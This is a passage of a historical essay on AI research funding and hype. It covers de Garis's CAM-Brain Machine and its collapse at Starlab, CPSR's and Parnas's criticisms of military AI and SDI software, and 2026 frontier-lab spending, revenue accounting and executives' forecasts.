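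De Garis got the idea from his doctoral work, in which he evolved small neural networks that moved a simulated four-legged creature. One network made it walk straight, another made it turn left, and others made it peck at food or mate. According to de Garis and Korkin (2001) in *An artificial brain*, he began to think that large numbers of such networks might add up to a brain. But a personal computer of the early 1990s could run at most about a dozen of them at a practical speed, so he decided to use special hardware. Genobyte, a Colorado company run by his co-author Michael Korkin, built it.

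*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the design. Each small network, or module, occupies a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells (13,824 in all) inside 72 reprogrammable chips. A cell can be blank, a neuron, or part of a fibre carrying signals to or from a neuron. The module's "chromosome", a string of about 91,000 bits, determines where the fibres turn and branch as they grow. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold.

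To evolve a module, the machine grows 30 to 100 circuits from different chromosomes, feeds them test signals and scores how closely their output matches what the engineer asked for. It keeps the best, mixes and mutates their chromosomes, and repeats the process for 200 to 600 generations. One module can require up to 60,000 trial circuits. An MIT machine that the group used earlier took up to 69 minutes to evolve a module, and at that rate 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days. The group expected the CAM-Brain Machine to evolve each module in about a second.

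The next step was to join the modules. The chips can hold only one at a time, so the machine loads a module, runs it briefly and stores its output. It then loads the next module, which can use that output as input. After running them all, it starts again.

The engineers evolved the circuits, so they did not have to understand them. Of one successful module, De Garis and colleagues admitted they had "no idea how the circuit does what it does". But people still had to decide what each module should do and how to connect the modules. McLennan (1999), in *Building Artificial Brains*, a student paper for Douglas Hofstadter's course "AI Hope and Hype", pointed out the contradiction. The group thought a single module of 1,000 neurons was too complex for people to design, yet it expected people to design a brain from 32,000 modules.

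### From a billion neurons to 40 million

When de Garis started in 1993, he set a target of a billion neurons by 2001. In the second year he put it in a paper's title, *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*. In a notice that Leitl (1997) forwarded to a mailing list as *FYI:COMP:de Garis*, de Garis described the usual reaction as "wait and see", with some scepticism about the billion neurons. He expected the new machine to change that. Korkin had signed the contract for it on Christmas Eve 1996 and was to deliver the full machine by the end of 1997.

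In a 1997 talk abstract, de Garis said he would reach a billion neurons on time, but the figures he gave there did not support that promise. He planned a brain of 10,000 modules with roughly 100 neurons each, or about one million neurons, a thousandth of the target. A billion would have taken 10 million modules of that size. He did propose a brain with 10 million modules, but as a national Japanese project that would employ 2,000 engineers from 2000 to 2005.

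He also said that his group had already created circuits containing 10 million neurons. He probably meant neurons grown in a computer's memory, not a working brain, because the technical article written in December 1998 still describes a system of about ten modules as a future step.

| Period | Neurons | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993–1997 | 1 billion by 2001 | A target |
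| 1998–1999 | Nearly 40 million | 32,768 modules × 1,152 neurons = 37.7 million |
| 2000–2001 | 75 million | Twice as many modules: 65,536 × 1,152 = 75.5 million |
| 2002 | "Nearly 100 million" | 64,000 modules × 1,000 neurons = 64 million |

De Garis and Korkin give a total of 75 million neurons and round the number of modules to 64,000. Using the nearest power of two, 65,536, gives almost exactly their total. The last figure is harder to explain. In his 2002 account, de Garis describes 64,000 modules of 1,000 neurons each, or 64 million in all, and even full modules would bring the total to only about 75 million.

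None of these numbers is a count of neurons in a working brain. Even the 1,152 is a maximum, because a module has that many places where a neuron could go, one for every block of 12 cells. De Garis and colleagues mentioned several hundred neurons in a module elsewhere in the same article.

He did lower the target openly. The abstract of a 1999 talk, *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, called a billion neurons the "original aim" and gave 40 million as the maximum. The December 1998 article made the same correction but added that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". The group estimated that an engineer would need half an hour to specify each module, so a million modules would take 120 engineers two years. The old number also stayed in circulation. Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999) reported nearly 40 million neurons in its main story and,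 further down, gave a billion by 2001 as the project's long-term aim.

### Why more neurons meant a slower brain

The technical papers contain enough detail to check another claim, that the machine could control a robot in real time. De Garis and colleagues estimated that this required 50 to 100 updates of every module, 10 to 20 times a second, or 500 to 2,000 updates a second. The machine could update about 150 billion cells a second, but it had to share them among all the modules:

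updates per second = cells updated per second ÷ (number of modules × 13,824).

This comes to about 1,100 updates a second with 10,000 modules, well within the range, and about 330 with the 32,768 modules of the 40-million-neuron brain. For the 75-million-neuron version, de Garis and Korkin gave 64,000 modules and a slightly lower rate of 130 billion cells a second, which works out to about 150 updates a second, less than a third of the minimum.

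They still wrote that this was fast enough to control the robot. Perhaps the earlier requirement was too strict, or they had a cleverer scheme in mind, such as updating the modules for movement more often than the rest, but they don't describe one in the article. By their published figures, the brain that suited the robot was the 10,000-module version, which would have held at most 11.5 million neurons.

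### A kitten for the cameras

The robot was a life-sized kitten called Robokoneko, later Robokitty, about 25 centimetres long and with 23 motors. Its brain would stay in the CAM-Brain Machine and control it by radio. De Garis and colleagues wrote that they chose a kitten because they thought it "would attract a lot of media attention". Their project at ATR, the Japanese institute, was due to end in 2001, and they wrote that more attention would make further funding more likely.

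The robot kitten was meant to let anyone, even without specialist training, see whether the artificial brain worked. A kitten that walked, pounced and followed a ball would have been much better evidence than a count of neurons. But de Garis received worldwide publicity before he had a robot to show, whereas DARPA's robot vehicle had to drive down a real road in front of visitors.

By March 1999, according to McLennan, the group had not built the kitten because it did not want to spend tens of thousands of dollars before it knew that evolved modules could control the legs. Testing up to 60,000 circuits on a real robot would have taken far too long, so the group simulated one. The full simulation was also too slow, so the engineers used a simplified kitten made of blocks, which learned to walk, bow, arch its back and do the breast stroke. McLennan found that encouraging and thought the group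 was "not far behind" its schedule, even though the planned brain had shrunk by 96 per cent.

The kitten's completion date kept slipping. In 1997 de Garis expected to put the evolved modules into the kitten in 1998, after which his group would start on house-cleaning robots. In 1999 the group hoped to finish the kitten by 2001. In the article they wrote in 2000, de Garis and Korkin said it would be running around the laboratory in "about 2 years". Over the same period, he brought forward his forecast for the industry. In 1997 he thought brain-like computers would be a trillion-dollar business in 20 years, and in 2000 he thought it might take about ten.

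That article had much else to interest a reporter, including a prediction of war over AI. Even the curved outer layer of the machine's casing represented a slice of human cortex, with a grey section ("grey matter") for the circuit boards and a white one for the power supply.

### What the machine evolved

The results that de Garis and colleagues published in 2000 came from software simulations of single modules. One module was meant to give a signal when exactly one of its two inputs was on. They wrote that failure at something so simple would have cast doubt on the whole approach. After about 20 generations, the best circuit scored 240 out of 256, losing the other points only because signals take time to cross the cube. Another module learned to tell a moving line from random dots. It produced 35 more pulses for the line than for the dots over 90 clock ticks.

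These results are real, and getting them from random starting points was not trivial, but they are far short of a robot kitten. De Garis and Korkin reported that a module could follow a complicated target curve fairly well only for a limited time. To keep a leg moving for longer, they would have had to chain several modules, each producing part of the movement. Even walking therefore depended on combining modules, which the group had not yet done.

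The hardware papers came out in 2001. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) presented some of the first results from the real machine, and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, including Korkin, 2001) reported similar experiments. Both papers are about single modules. In both abstracts, De Garis and his colleagues wrote that the machine can run a 75-million-neuron brain, then added that single modules must evolve well enough before anyone can build one.

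There were reasons to doubt that they would. The group had cut each neuron's signal from eight bits to one so that the model would fit on the chips. De Garis and his colleagues conceded that this might have limited what the modules could learn to do, and that some modules had not evolved as their designers wished.

None of these papers reports a brain made of several modules running on the machine. The largest circuit they describe on the hardware has about 1,000 neurons, compared with the advertised 75 million. Somebody may have connected a few modules without writing it up. But when de Garis looked back in 2002, he was bitter and keen to show that the machine had worked, so he would surely have mentioned it if he had seen even a small brain run. The feat he called "breath taking" was evolving single modules in a few seconds.

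The speed was a real achievement. Even allowing for shorter runs, a time of a few seconds was roughly 200 times faster than the MIT machine's. But the title of de Garis and Korkin (2002), *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, a journal article that appeared after the laboratory's bankruptcy, still described the machine as one that "updates a 75 million neuron artificial brain for real-time robot control". Journals are slow to publish, so de Garis and Korkin may have chosen the title while they still hoped to build the brain.

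### De Garis's account of the failure

Almost everything known about the end of the project comes from de Garis's account, which Broderick reposted. De Garis wrote it because people kept asking what had happened to the machines after all the publicity. He was angry with Starlab's chief executive, Walter De Brouwer, and with his own "hardware colleague", evidently Korkin, though he named neither.

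Starlab's machine arrived in the summer of 2000. The building had poor air-conditioning, and the power often failed when somebody switched the machine on. De Garis thought these problems gave De Brouwer the impression that the machine was a dud. The technical papers partly support his account. Each chip had a sensor that stopped the machine's clock if the chip got too hot, so poor cooling alone could have made a working machine look broken. The power cuts are harder to explain, because the machine was designed to draw only one kilowatt, less than an electric kettle. Either the wiring was very bad or the finished machine drew much more power than planned.

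According to de Garis, the machine worked properly once Starlab had moved to a bigger building. He dates the move to November 2001, but this must be a mistake, because Starlab had gone bankrupt that June. He probably meant November 2000. By then, de Garis says, De Brouwer was too stressed to read emails from him about the machine and would "explode like a petulant child" at any mention of the contract.

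Starlab had not paid Korkin the full $500,000. Korkin sent De Brouwer a threatening email, which made matters worse. Korkin could update the machine's software over the internet, and he eventually used this access to switch it off. De Garis had seen it running for about a month.

He was the obvious person to tell De Brouwer, the chief executive, that the research would stop unless Korkin got his money. But he had $100,000 of his own in Starlab, and wrote that he was therefore "hardly going to" bang his fist on De Brouwer's table. By his own account, he was also in a poor state because his wife had died in January 2000.

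In mid-2001, Starlab seemed likely to get a bridge loan (a short-term loan to cover it until other money arrived), part of which would go to Korkin. De Garis left for his summer conferences expecting the problem to be solved by the time he returned, but the laboratory went bankrupt instead.

De Garis first says that the bankruptcy ended the project, but later writes that switching off the machine "killed" it. If the second account is right, the research had stopped before the bankruptcy, over a bill that was small for an institute of that size. Neither De Brouwer nor Korkin seems to have published his side. Korkin might say that he had delivered a working machine and was entitled to his money. De Brouwer might have had other creditors to pay first, or might have believed that the machine he bought did not work. De Garis also doesn't say whether the modules evolved well enough, although the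 whole brain, as he described it in his papers, depended on this.

### The bankruptcy and the dot-com crash

The artificial brain probably did not cause Starlab to close. According to a Physics Forums post by Christopher Altman, who had lived at the laboratory, the institute was privately funded and employed more than 100 scientists when it closed on 12 June 2001, in fields including intelligent clothing, stem cells, protein folding and the physics of time travel. If each scientist cost $50,000 a year, a cautious guess, salaries came to $5 million a year, and the full price of the machine would have covered them for about five weeks.

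The dot-com crash fits the timing better. De Brouwer had made his career in computer magazines and internet companies, and he founded Starlab in 1996, when investors were eager for such ventures. American technology shares peaked in March 2000, a month after de Garis arrived, and had lost more than half their value by the time the institute closed. Starlab was a private laboratory with no products to sell, and the spring of 2001 was a terrible time for it to seek a loan. But the crash's role is inferred from these dates. Starlab's accounts, or a letter from a lender explaining why the loan fell through, would be much better evidence.

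The people involved have added little. In *Discovery Channel Special*, Altman writes that the laboratory "came up short on research grants" and that he personally asked the American president for $1 million. He wrote this more than twenty years later, in a piece largely about his own achievements, so it is weak evidence that Starlab was short of money from several sources. A biography of De Brouwer on a Stanford Law School conference site credits him and Nicholas Negroponte, of MIT's Media Lab, with founding "Europe's premier" institute of its kind.

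Belgian authorities had reportedly offered about $1 million, enough to pay for the machine twice. If de Garis's publicity helped attract that money, the promise worked as fundraising. It is unclear how much of the money arrived or what Starlab spent it on, but Korkin still went without part of his fee.

The bankruptcy also doesn't fully explain why nobody built the brain. Of the four machines, one was at ATR in Japan, where research had begun in December 1999, another was elsewhere in Europe, and Korkin kept a third. De Garis mentions no unpaid bill at ATR. In 2002 he guessed that the machines in Japan and Europe were "gathering dust", and he attributed this to Korkin's departure. If he was right, the project depended on one engineer as well as one funder.

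The machine also depended on one family of chips. Xilinx, the manufacturer, had stopped making them by 2000, and its newer chips were harder to reconfigure in small pieces, as the evolutionary method required. De Garis accepted that he would have had to build a new machine every five years anyway. By the summer of 2002 he was at Utah State University, looking for money for the next machine. He and his assistants had learned to program the chips themselves, so that no supplier could switch the new machine off.

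## Warnings of danger inside projects that needed money

While de Garis was raising money for his artificial brain, he was telling the press that machines like it could lead to a war that killed billions. Most critics of the four projects doubted that the machines would work, but a warning of harm may become more serious as a project succeeds. It can also apply to a machine that works badly but well enough for somebody to rely on it.

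Suppose a critic says that a robot scout might one day shoot civilians. Its builders can change the work, for example by designing the scout so that it cannot carry a gun. They can answer the critic, perhaps by arguing that an officer will always decide when to fire. Or they can use the warning to sell the robot, by telling generals that even the critics expect it to be a formidable weapon. Unless a good answer shows that no change is needed, only changing the work makes anyone safer.

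### Computers in situations that nobody foresaw

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Lynn Conway worked until she left for DARPA. Its members worried about nuclear war and the role of computers in nuclear weapons. The group incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before President Reagan announced a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which soon became known as Star Wars.

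SDI was a separate sister programme of Strategic Computing. But many people thought that one was a cover for the other, because Cooper had named both and some of the missile-defence research had started at DARPA. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes a 1988 paper by Chris Hables Gray, who considered the missile-defence software conceptually part of Strategic Computing, though administered separately. Strategic Computing's leaders denied any such connection.

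Three members of CPSR, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of Strategic Computing in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it. They concentrated on a promise near the beginning of the plan that the new machines would cope when an enemy did something unexpected. DARPA (1983) had complained that existing computers had "inflexible program logic" and adapted poorly in such cases. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations.

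A program depends on its designers' assumptions about the world, and it may have no way to detect when one is wrong. In October 1960, for example, a new American early-warning radar in Greenland gave a false warning of a massive missile attack because its designers had not allowed for signals bouncing off the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

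Testing cannot show whether a system will cope with unforeseen situations, because testers can stage only the ones that somebody has thought of. More tests make the system safer in known situations, but they also make people more willing to rely on it, which is dangerous if an enemy is looking for a situation that the testers missed.

People also misjudge strange situations, and the magazine's summary of the assessment conceded that neither humans nor machines can be reliable in a military crisis. But a person who has time may notice that something is odd and wait. The warning therefore applied least to the navy's planning system, because officers could read a plan before acting on it. It applied more to a pilot's assistant in combat, and most to missile defence, where a computer might have to fire before anyone could reach the president.

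CPSR also objected to machines making any decisions about killing. Its members asked who would write a robot tank's rules for opening fire, and how the tank would recognise friendly troops, women or children. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called DARPA's land vehicle "a sort of traveling free fire zone". The planned vehicle was only a scout, but DARPA also invited readers to imagine fully autonomous vehicles on "attack missions".

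Ornstein thought AI had been full of "false promises and hype". This view is consistent with fearing the technology, because an unreliable machine is most dangerous when somebody believes the promises and puts it in charge.

### What DARPA did about it

Cooper answered the assessment in the same journal in March 1985, and Ornstein and others published rejoinders that August. Jacky, a fellow critic, calls the Defense Department's responses "blustering" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* and accuses computer scientists who defended the programme of evasion. Because Jacky took part in the dispute, his description shows how the critics took the replies but doesn't establish whether the replies were sound.

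Cooper had already handled a similar question badly in the Senate. On 25 April 1984 he and other officials defended SDI before the Foreign Relations Committee. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked about a system that would attack Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. They wanted to know how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire, and whether the president could realistically hear about the attack and make an informed choice. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When they persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden replied that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". Members of CPSR decided that they did not want Cooper in charge of Strategic Computing either.

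The senators had asked about defensive weapons in space, not about launching nuclear missiles, but a computer that fired those weapons on a false alarm could still have started a war. The question was also practical, since an official could have answered it by estimating how many minutes were available and describing what the computer would do if nobody replied.

Cooper did not believe in SDI. He later told Roland and Shiman that he had not expected its technologies to succeed in his lifetime, and that he had "dumped" as many of them as he could into the new organisation to get rid of them. His superior, Richard DeLauer, also thought that missile defence would not work and would drain money from better programmes. Cooper therefore privately shared the distrust of the programme felt by the senators who were asking him for reassurance, though for a different reason. They feared an automatic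 war, while he and DeLauer were protecting DARPA's budget.

There is no sign that CPSR's criticism changed the plan for Strategic Computing. All three military applications went ahead, and the Defense Science Board's panel suggested more, including electronic warfare and supply planning. DARPA did give up missile defence, but only because the White House made SDI independent, fearing that hostile Pentagon officials would stifle it. According to Gizmodo, the land vehicle was cancelled because it was not ready for battle, and the whole programme ended because of slow technical progress rather than fear of what it might produce.

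Opposition to "killer robots" could raise the programme's standing in the Pentagon, even if DARPA never quoted its critics. This was partly because the critics and the programme's promoters described much the same future. According to Schwartz, Pentagon officials told Congress to expect "wars by computer", which the side with the better technology would win. CPSR saw that prospect as a reason to stop the programme, but a general could see it as a reason to fund it.

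Money also divided the people who might have supported CPSR. Researchers who applied for grants mostly worried about which universities would get them. The assessment's other main complaint was that DARPA wanted to tie computer science research more closely to military goals. If DARPA succeeded, more of the people best able to judge a military system would depend for funding on the agency building it.

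### Parnas resigns from the missile-defence panel

The best-known warning about military computing came from David Parnas, a paid adviser to the Pentagon. In May 1985 the organisation running SDI asked him to join a panel on the computers that would manage a battle against incoming missiles. He recalled that it paid $1,000 a day (Parnas, 1988, in *SDI*). The panel had nine members (The New York Times, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, 1985). Parnas resigned on 28 June. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* that no other scientist hired by the SDI office was known to have quit.

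Parnas was hard to dismiss as an opponent of the military, because he had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since the early 1970s and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft. With his letter of resignation he sent eight short essays, later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). In them he left politics aside and argued that nobody could build trustworthy missile-defence software.

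He begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer makes a beam slightly thinner, it becomes slightly weaker, so engineers can learn a lot about the cases in between from a few tests. In software, changing one digit can change everything that follows. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a billion possible combinations, and testing them at a thousand a second would take 12 days. With 60 conditions, it would take more than 36 million years.

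Ordinary military software becomes reliable through use. Programmers fly to navy ships by helicopter to correct it, and Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks that had served in Vietnam. A missile-defence system could not improve in this way, because the battle would be over before anyone could repair a mistake. Nobody could test it realistically without a full-scale nuclear attack. Its designers would not know what the enemy's decoys looked like, or which of their own computers would survive the first minutes.

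Parnas did not expect AI to help. Builders of expert systems tended to add a new rule whenever the old ones did not handle a case, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict. The programs he had examined closely dealt with a few obvious cases, which their builders could demonstrate spectacularly. The method also requires an expert to interview, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

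Other computer scientists disagreed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *Computing for SDI*, a July 1985 draft, that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex program. That is true, but it does not answer Parnas's main point. Verifying a program means proving that it meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an attack whose details the enemy would choose. The proofs Parnas had seen were also for programs well under 500 lines long.

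Some people told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had resigned too hastily, since the panel existed to find such problems and try to solve them. He had served for about two months, and the objection is fair if the panel was free to conclude that a problem had no solution. But the panel's job was to recommend a research programme, and Parnas wrote that every member stood to profit if SDI continued.

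The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), apparently the work of the panel he had left, judged the software achievable but called battle management the "paramount" problem in strategic defence. It recommended a looser network of computers that would be easier to test than a tightly coordinated one. This was a real attempt to change the work, but the report also used the warning to argue for funding more software research, and it left the goal unchanged.

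### "Good for my laboratory"

Parnas's last essay was about colleagues who told him they agreed that nobody could build the software, but wanted SDI to go on anyway because it might pay for some good research. He asked whether this was honest towards the American public, who were paying because they hoped for protection, but left the question open, saying he was no expert on moral matters. He also objected on practical grounds. In his experience, the Pentagon's research managers often did not understand what they were buying, so a huge programme with an impossible goal was a poor way to find good research.

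Parnas was blunter two years later. In the Peace Magazine interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said that scientists who knew Reagan's shield was not real had repeatedly told him "but it is good for my laboratory". He had letters from old friends who thought any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He thought they said so without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted.

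Parnas named none of these people, and a public quarrel had given him reason to think poorly of them. But Cooper's account of SDI supports his, as does the example of the researcher who was ready to call Strategic Computing a success once the money had arrived. For SDI's initial budget, officials took $1.6 billion of existing missile-defence research and added $400 million so that the total would match the president's rhetoric.

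If the only risk in such a bargain is that the machine will not work, the public loses some money but gains some research. The bargain is more harmful if leaders come to believe in the shield and take risks because of it. Parnas also feared that work on SDI would prompt other countries to build more nuclear weapons. Scientists who kept their doubts to themselves were therefore withholding information about a danger as well as the chance of failure.

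Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts at once for speaking out. He did not, though he later decided that he wanted no more from the US military. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that he repeated his warning to a congressional committee in December 1985. He had a professorship and a strong reputation, so his experience is weak evidence of what would have happened to a junior researcher whose salary came from a grant.

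### De Garis warns about his own work

De Garis warned of danger from the kind of work he was doing himself. *Hugo de Garis*, a friendly profile written by a fellow researcher while de Garis was at Starlab, describes his prediction that late in the twenty-first century, humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", or artificial intellects, far more capable than people. "Cosmists" would want to create them as the next stage in the evolution of intelligence. "Terrans" would fear that artilects might destroy humanity and would be willing to kill billions of people to prevent the Cosmists from building them, so people would start the war before any machine did harm.

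"I feel I am part of the problem," he said. Because he was helping to pioneer brain building, he felt a strong moral obligation to make the public discuss who or what should be the dominant species, so he tried to "raise the alarm" in the world's media.

The warning does not seem to have restrained his work. His published plans include no maximum size for the machines he would build, no refusal of certain funders, and no requirement for public agreement before further work. In 2002, after Starlab's bankruptcy, he was looking for money to build the next machine.

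His forecasts are a partial defence of his decision to continue the work. In the same profile he said that real AI was still many decades away and that researchers did not have "a clue" how the brain worked. If he was right, stopping in 2000 would have done little to prevent a war near the end of the century, while starting the debate early might have helped. This position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his prediction from the same period that brain-like computers might be a trillion-dollar business within about ten years.

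The warning was also good publicity. It implied that his research was a step towards machines that people would fight a world war over, although the largest circuit his group had reported on the hardware had about 1,000 neurons. Alongside the danger, the profile mentions that the *Guinness Book of World Records* listed his machine as the world's largest artificial brain, and that the robot kitten would have a billion neurons, a target he had already lowered. He understood the value of publicity, since his group had chosen a kitten partly for the attention it would attract.

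None of this shows that de Garis was insincere. Calling himself part of the problem was an odd way to reassure a funder, and the publicity does not seem to have brought in enough money, because the profile reports that Starlab paid his salary without giving the brain project the support it needed. He probably believed the warning and also enjoyed the attention it brought. The profile compared him with Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who had recently warned about dangerous technologies while working on others, whereas de Garis was warning about the technology he was trying to build.

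## What AI companies promise their investors today

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had warned investors in its prospectus of a possible "existential risk" to humanity from its own technology, whereas de Garis gave his warnings to the press. Anthropic issued the warning in September 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the same document, it listed $518 billion of future payments for computing and infrastructure, which is more than seven years of revenue at the rate of its sales in the third quarter of 2026.

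Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. All three need far more money than the earlier projects, and they get most of it from investors, customers and parent companies rather than governments.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) breaks down this total, which Bloomberg calculated. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Future leases made up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some run for 30 years. The count is rough because each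 company reports its commitments differently and some of the money is unrelated to data centres.

DARPA's 1983 plan made its later budgets depend on progress, and Japan's finance ministry funded MITI one year at a time. By contrast, a company that has signed a 30-year lease owes the rent even if AI improves more slowly than it expected. It may find another use for the building, but it can no longer wait to see how the research goes before committing.

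*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts combined capital spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. At that rate, the five companies spend $1 billion, the extra amount DARPA got for Strategic Computing, about every eleven hours, without adjusting for inflation. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in.

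OpenAI has no older business to cover its costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion. That is a loss of $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the previous quarter. The adjusted figures leave out what OpenAI pays its staff in shares. A Chinese report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), puts that cost at $2.6 billion, which would bring the third-quarter loss to $1.35 per dollar.

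Anthropic was much closer to breaking even. In the same quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. Its adjusted result, which excludes some costs, was a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue.

Investors were still willing to value both companies very highly. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares in November. OpenAI's valuation was about 25 times its annualised revenue, a price that makes sense only if investors expect much more growth.

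### How $70 billion became $50 billion

Annualised revenue is an estimate of a year's sales based on a shorter period, often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's sales in September were a little over $4 billion, or about $50 billion a year. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four would give $40 billion. The monthly figure is more up to date for a company that is growing quickly, but using it means assuming that customers will keep spending at their latest rate.

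On 29 September Mills reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, similar to a figure the company had given investors at an event. Nine days later it emerged that OpenAI had told investors its September annualised revenue was almost $50 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic.

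OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who has to deliver the service. Investors wanted comparable figures, so OpenAI's revenue was "grossed up" to match Anthropic's method.

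In an invented example, OpenAI records $50 billion in revenue, including $5 billion from sales through partners. It keeps $20 of every $100 that customers pay through those partners, so these customers spend $25 billion in total. Counting all of that spending would raise OpenAI's revenue to $70 billion, but the extra $20 billion would belong to the partners.

The share of sales that OpenAI's partners take is not public, but if it explains the whole $20 billion gap between the two totals, it must be at least 29 per cent. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 per cent of what it earns through them. At that rate, OpenAI's partners would have needed sales of $125 billion a year to produce the gap, far more than the larger total of $70 billion. The $70 billion figure was therefore a reasonable measure of what customers were spending on OpenAI's models, but a poor guide to how much money the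 company had for computers and salaries.

Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on how clearly it explained the first figure to the investors who heard it, and that is not public either. Shares in AI companies fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders had suggested. That reads too much into it, since OpenAI had not lost any sales. Still, the correction took only nine days, whereas de Garis's target of a billion neurons kept appearing in the press after he had lowered it.

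### Five forecasts and their results

Company leaders have also made forecasts with dates. The table includes one revenue target, which Reuters reported from unnamed sources.

| Forecast | Original wording or figure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human | "probably next year, within two years" | Missed |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code | "in three to six months" | Met at Anthropic, by Amodei's account; too early for Google |
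| Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025: a new ability in 2026 | "systems that can figure out novel insights" | Came true |
| Anthropic's internal target, October 2025: annualised revenue in 2026 | $20 billion to $26 billion | Passed $65 billion in July 2026 |
| Altman, October 2025: a goal for OpenAI's own research | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Realistic, but hard to score |

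Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He added that within twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90 per cent of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

Google was slower, although it is one of the most advanced users of the technology. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. In April 2026, more than a year after Amodei spoke, AI did about three-quarters of the work on 44 per cent of code changes. By September that share had reached 91 per cent, and AI was writing more than 75 per cent of the production code. Amodei was right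 about the direction, but his timing was roughly a year too early for a company like Google.

Google had said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. The public evidence did not support a rise to 90 per cent across the industry by September 2025, so the industry-wide forecast was an overpromise. It may have been well founded for Anthropic alone, because Amodei could see how quickly his own staff were changing the way they worked.

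Musk was speaking to the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a large shareholder in his car company, Tesla. By April 2026 AI could beat specialists at some tasks, but it was not generally smarter than the smartest human. In November the head of Google DeepMind still described artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a long-term goal without a settled definition. Musk had told *The New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. He has kept moving his date back as it approached, much as Lenat did for Cyc.

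Altman's forecast of novel insights came true almost at once. In January 2026 AI systems proved several unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and much harder results followed. His goal of a research intern is more difficult to judge because he named no test for it. If an intern is a program that runs experiments under a researcher's supervision, Google's AI agents were doing that by November. But an intern might also be expected to notice when an experiment makes no sense, which is harder to check. When Altman announced the goal, he warned that OpenAI "may totally fail" to reach it, whereas DARPA's charts included no such warning.

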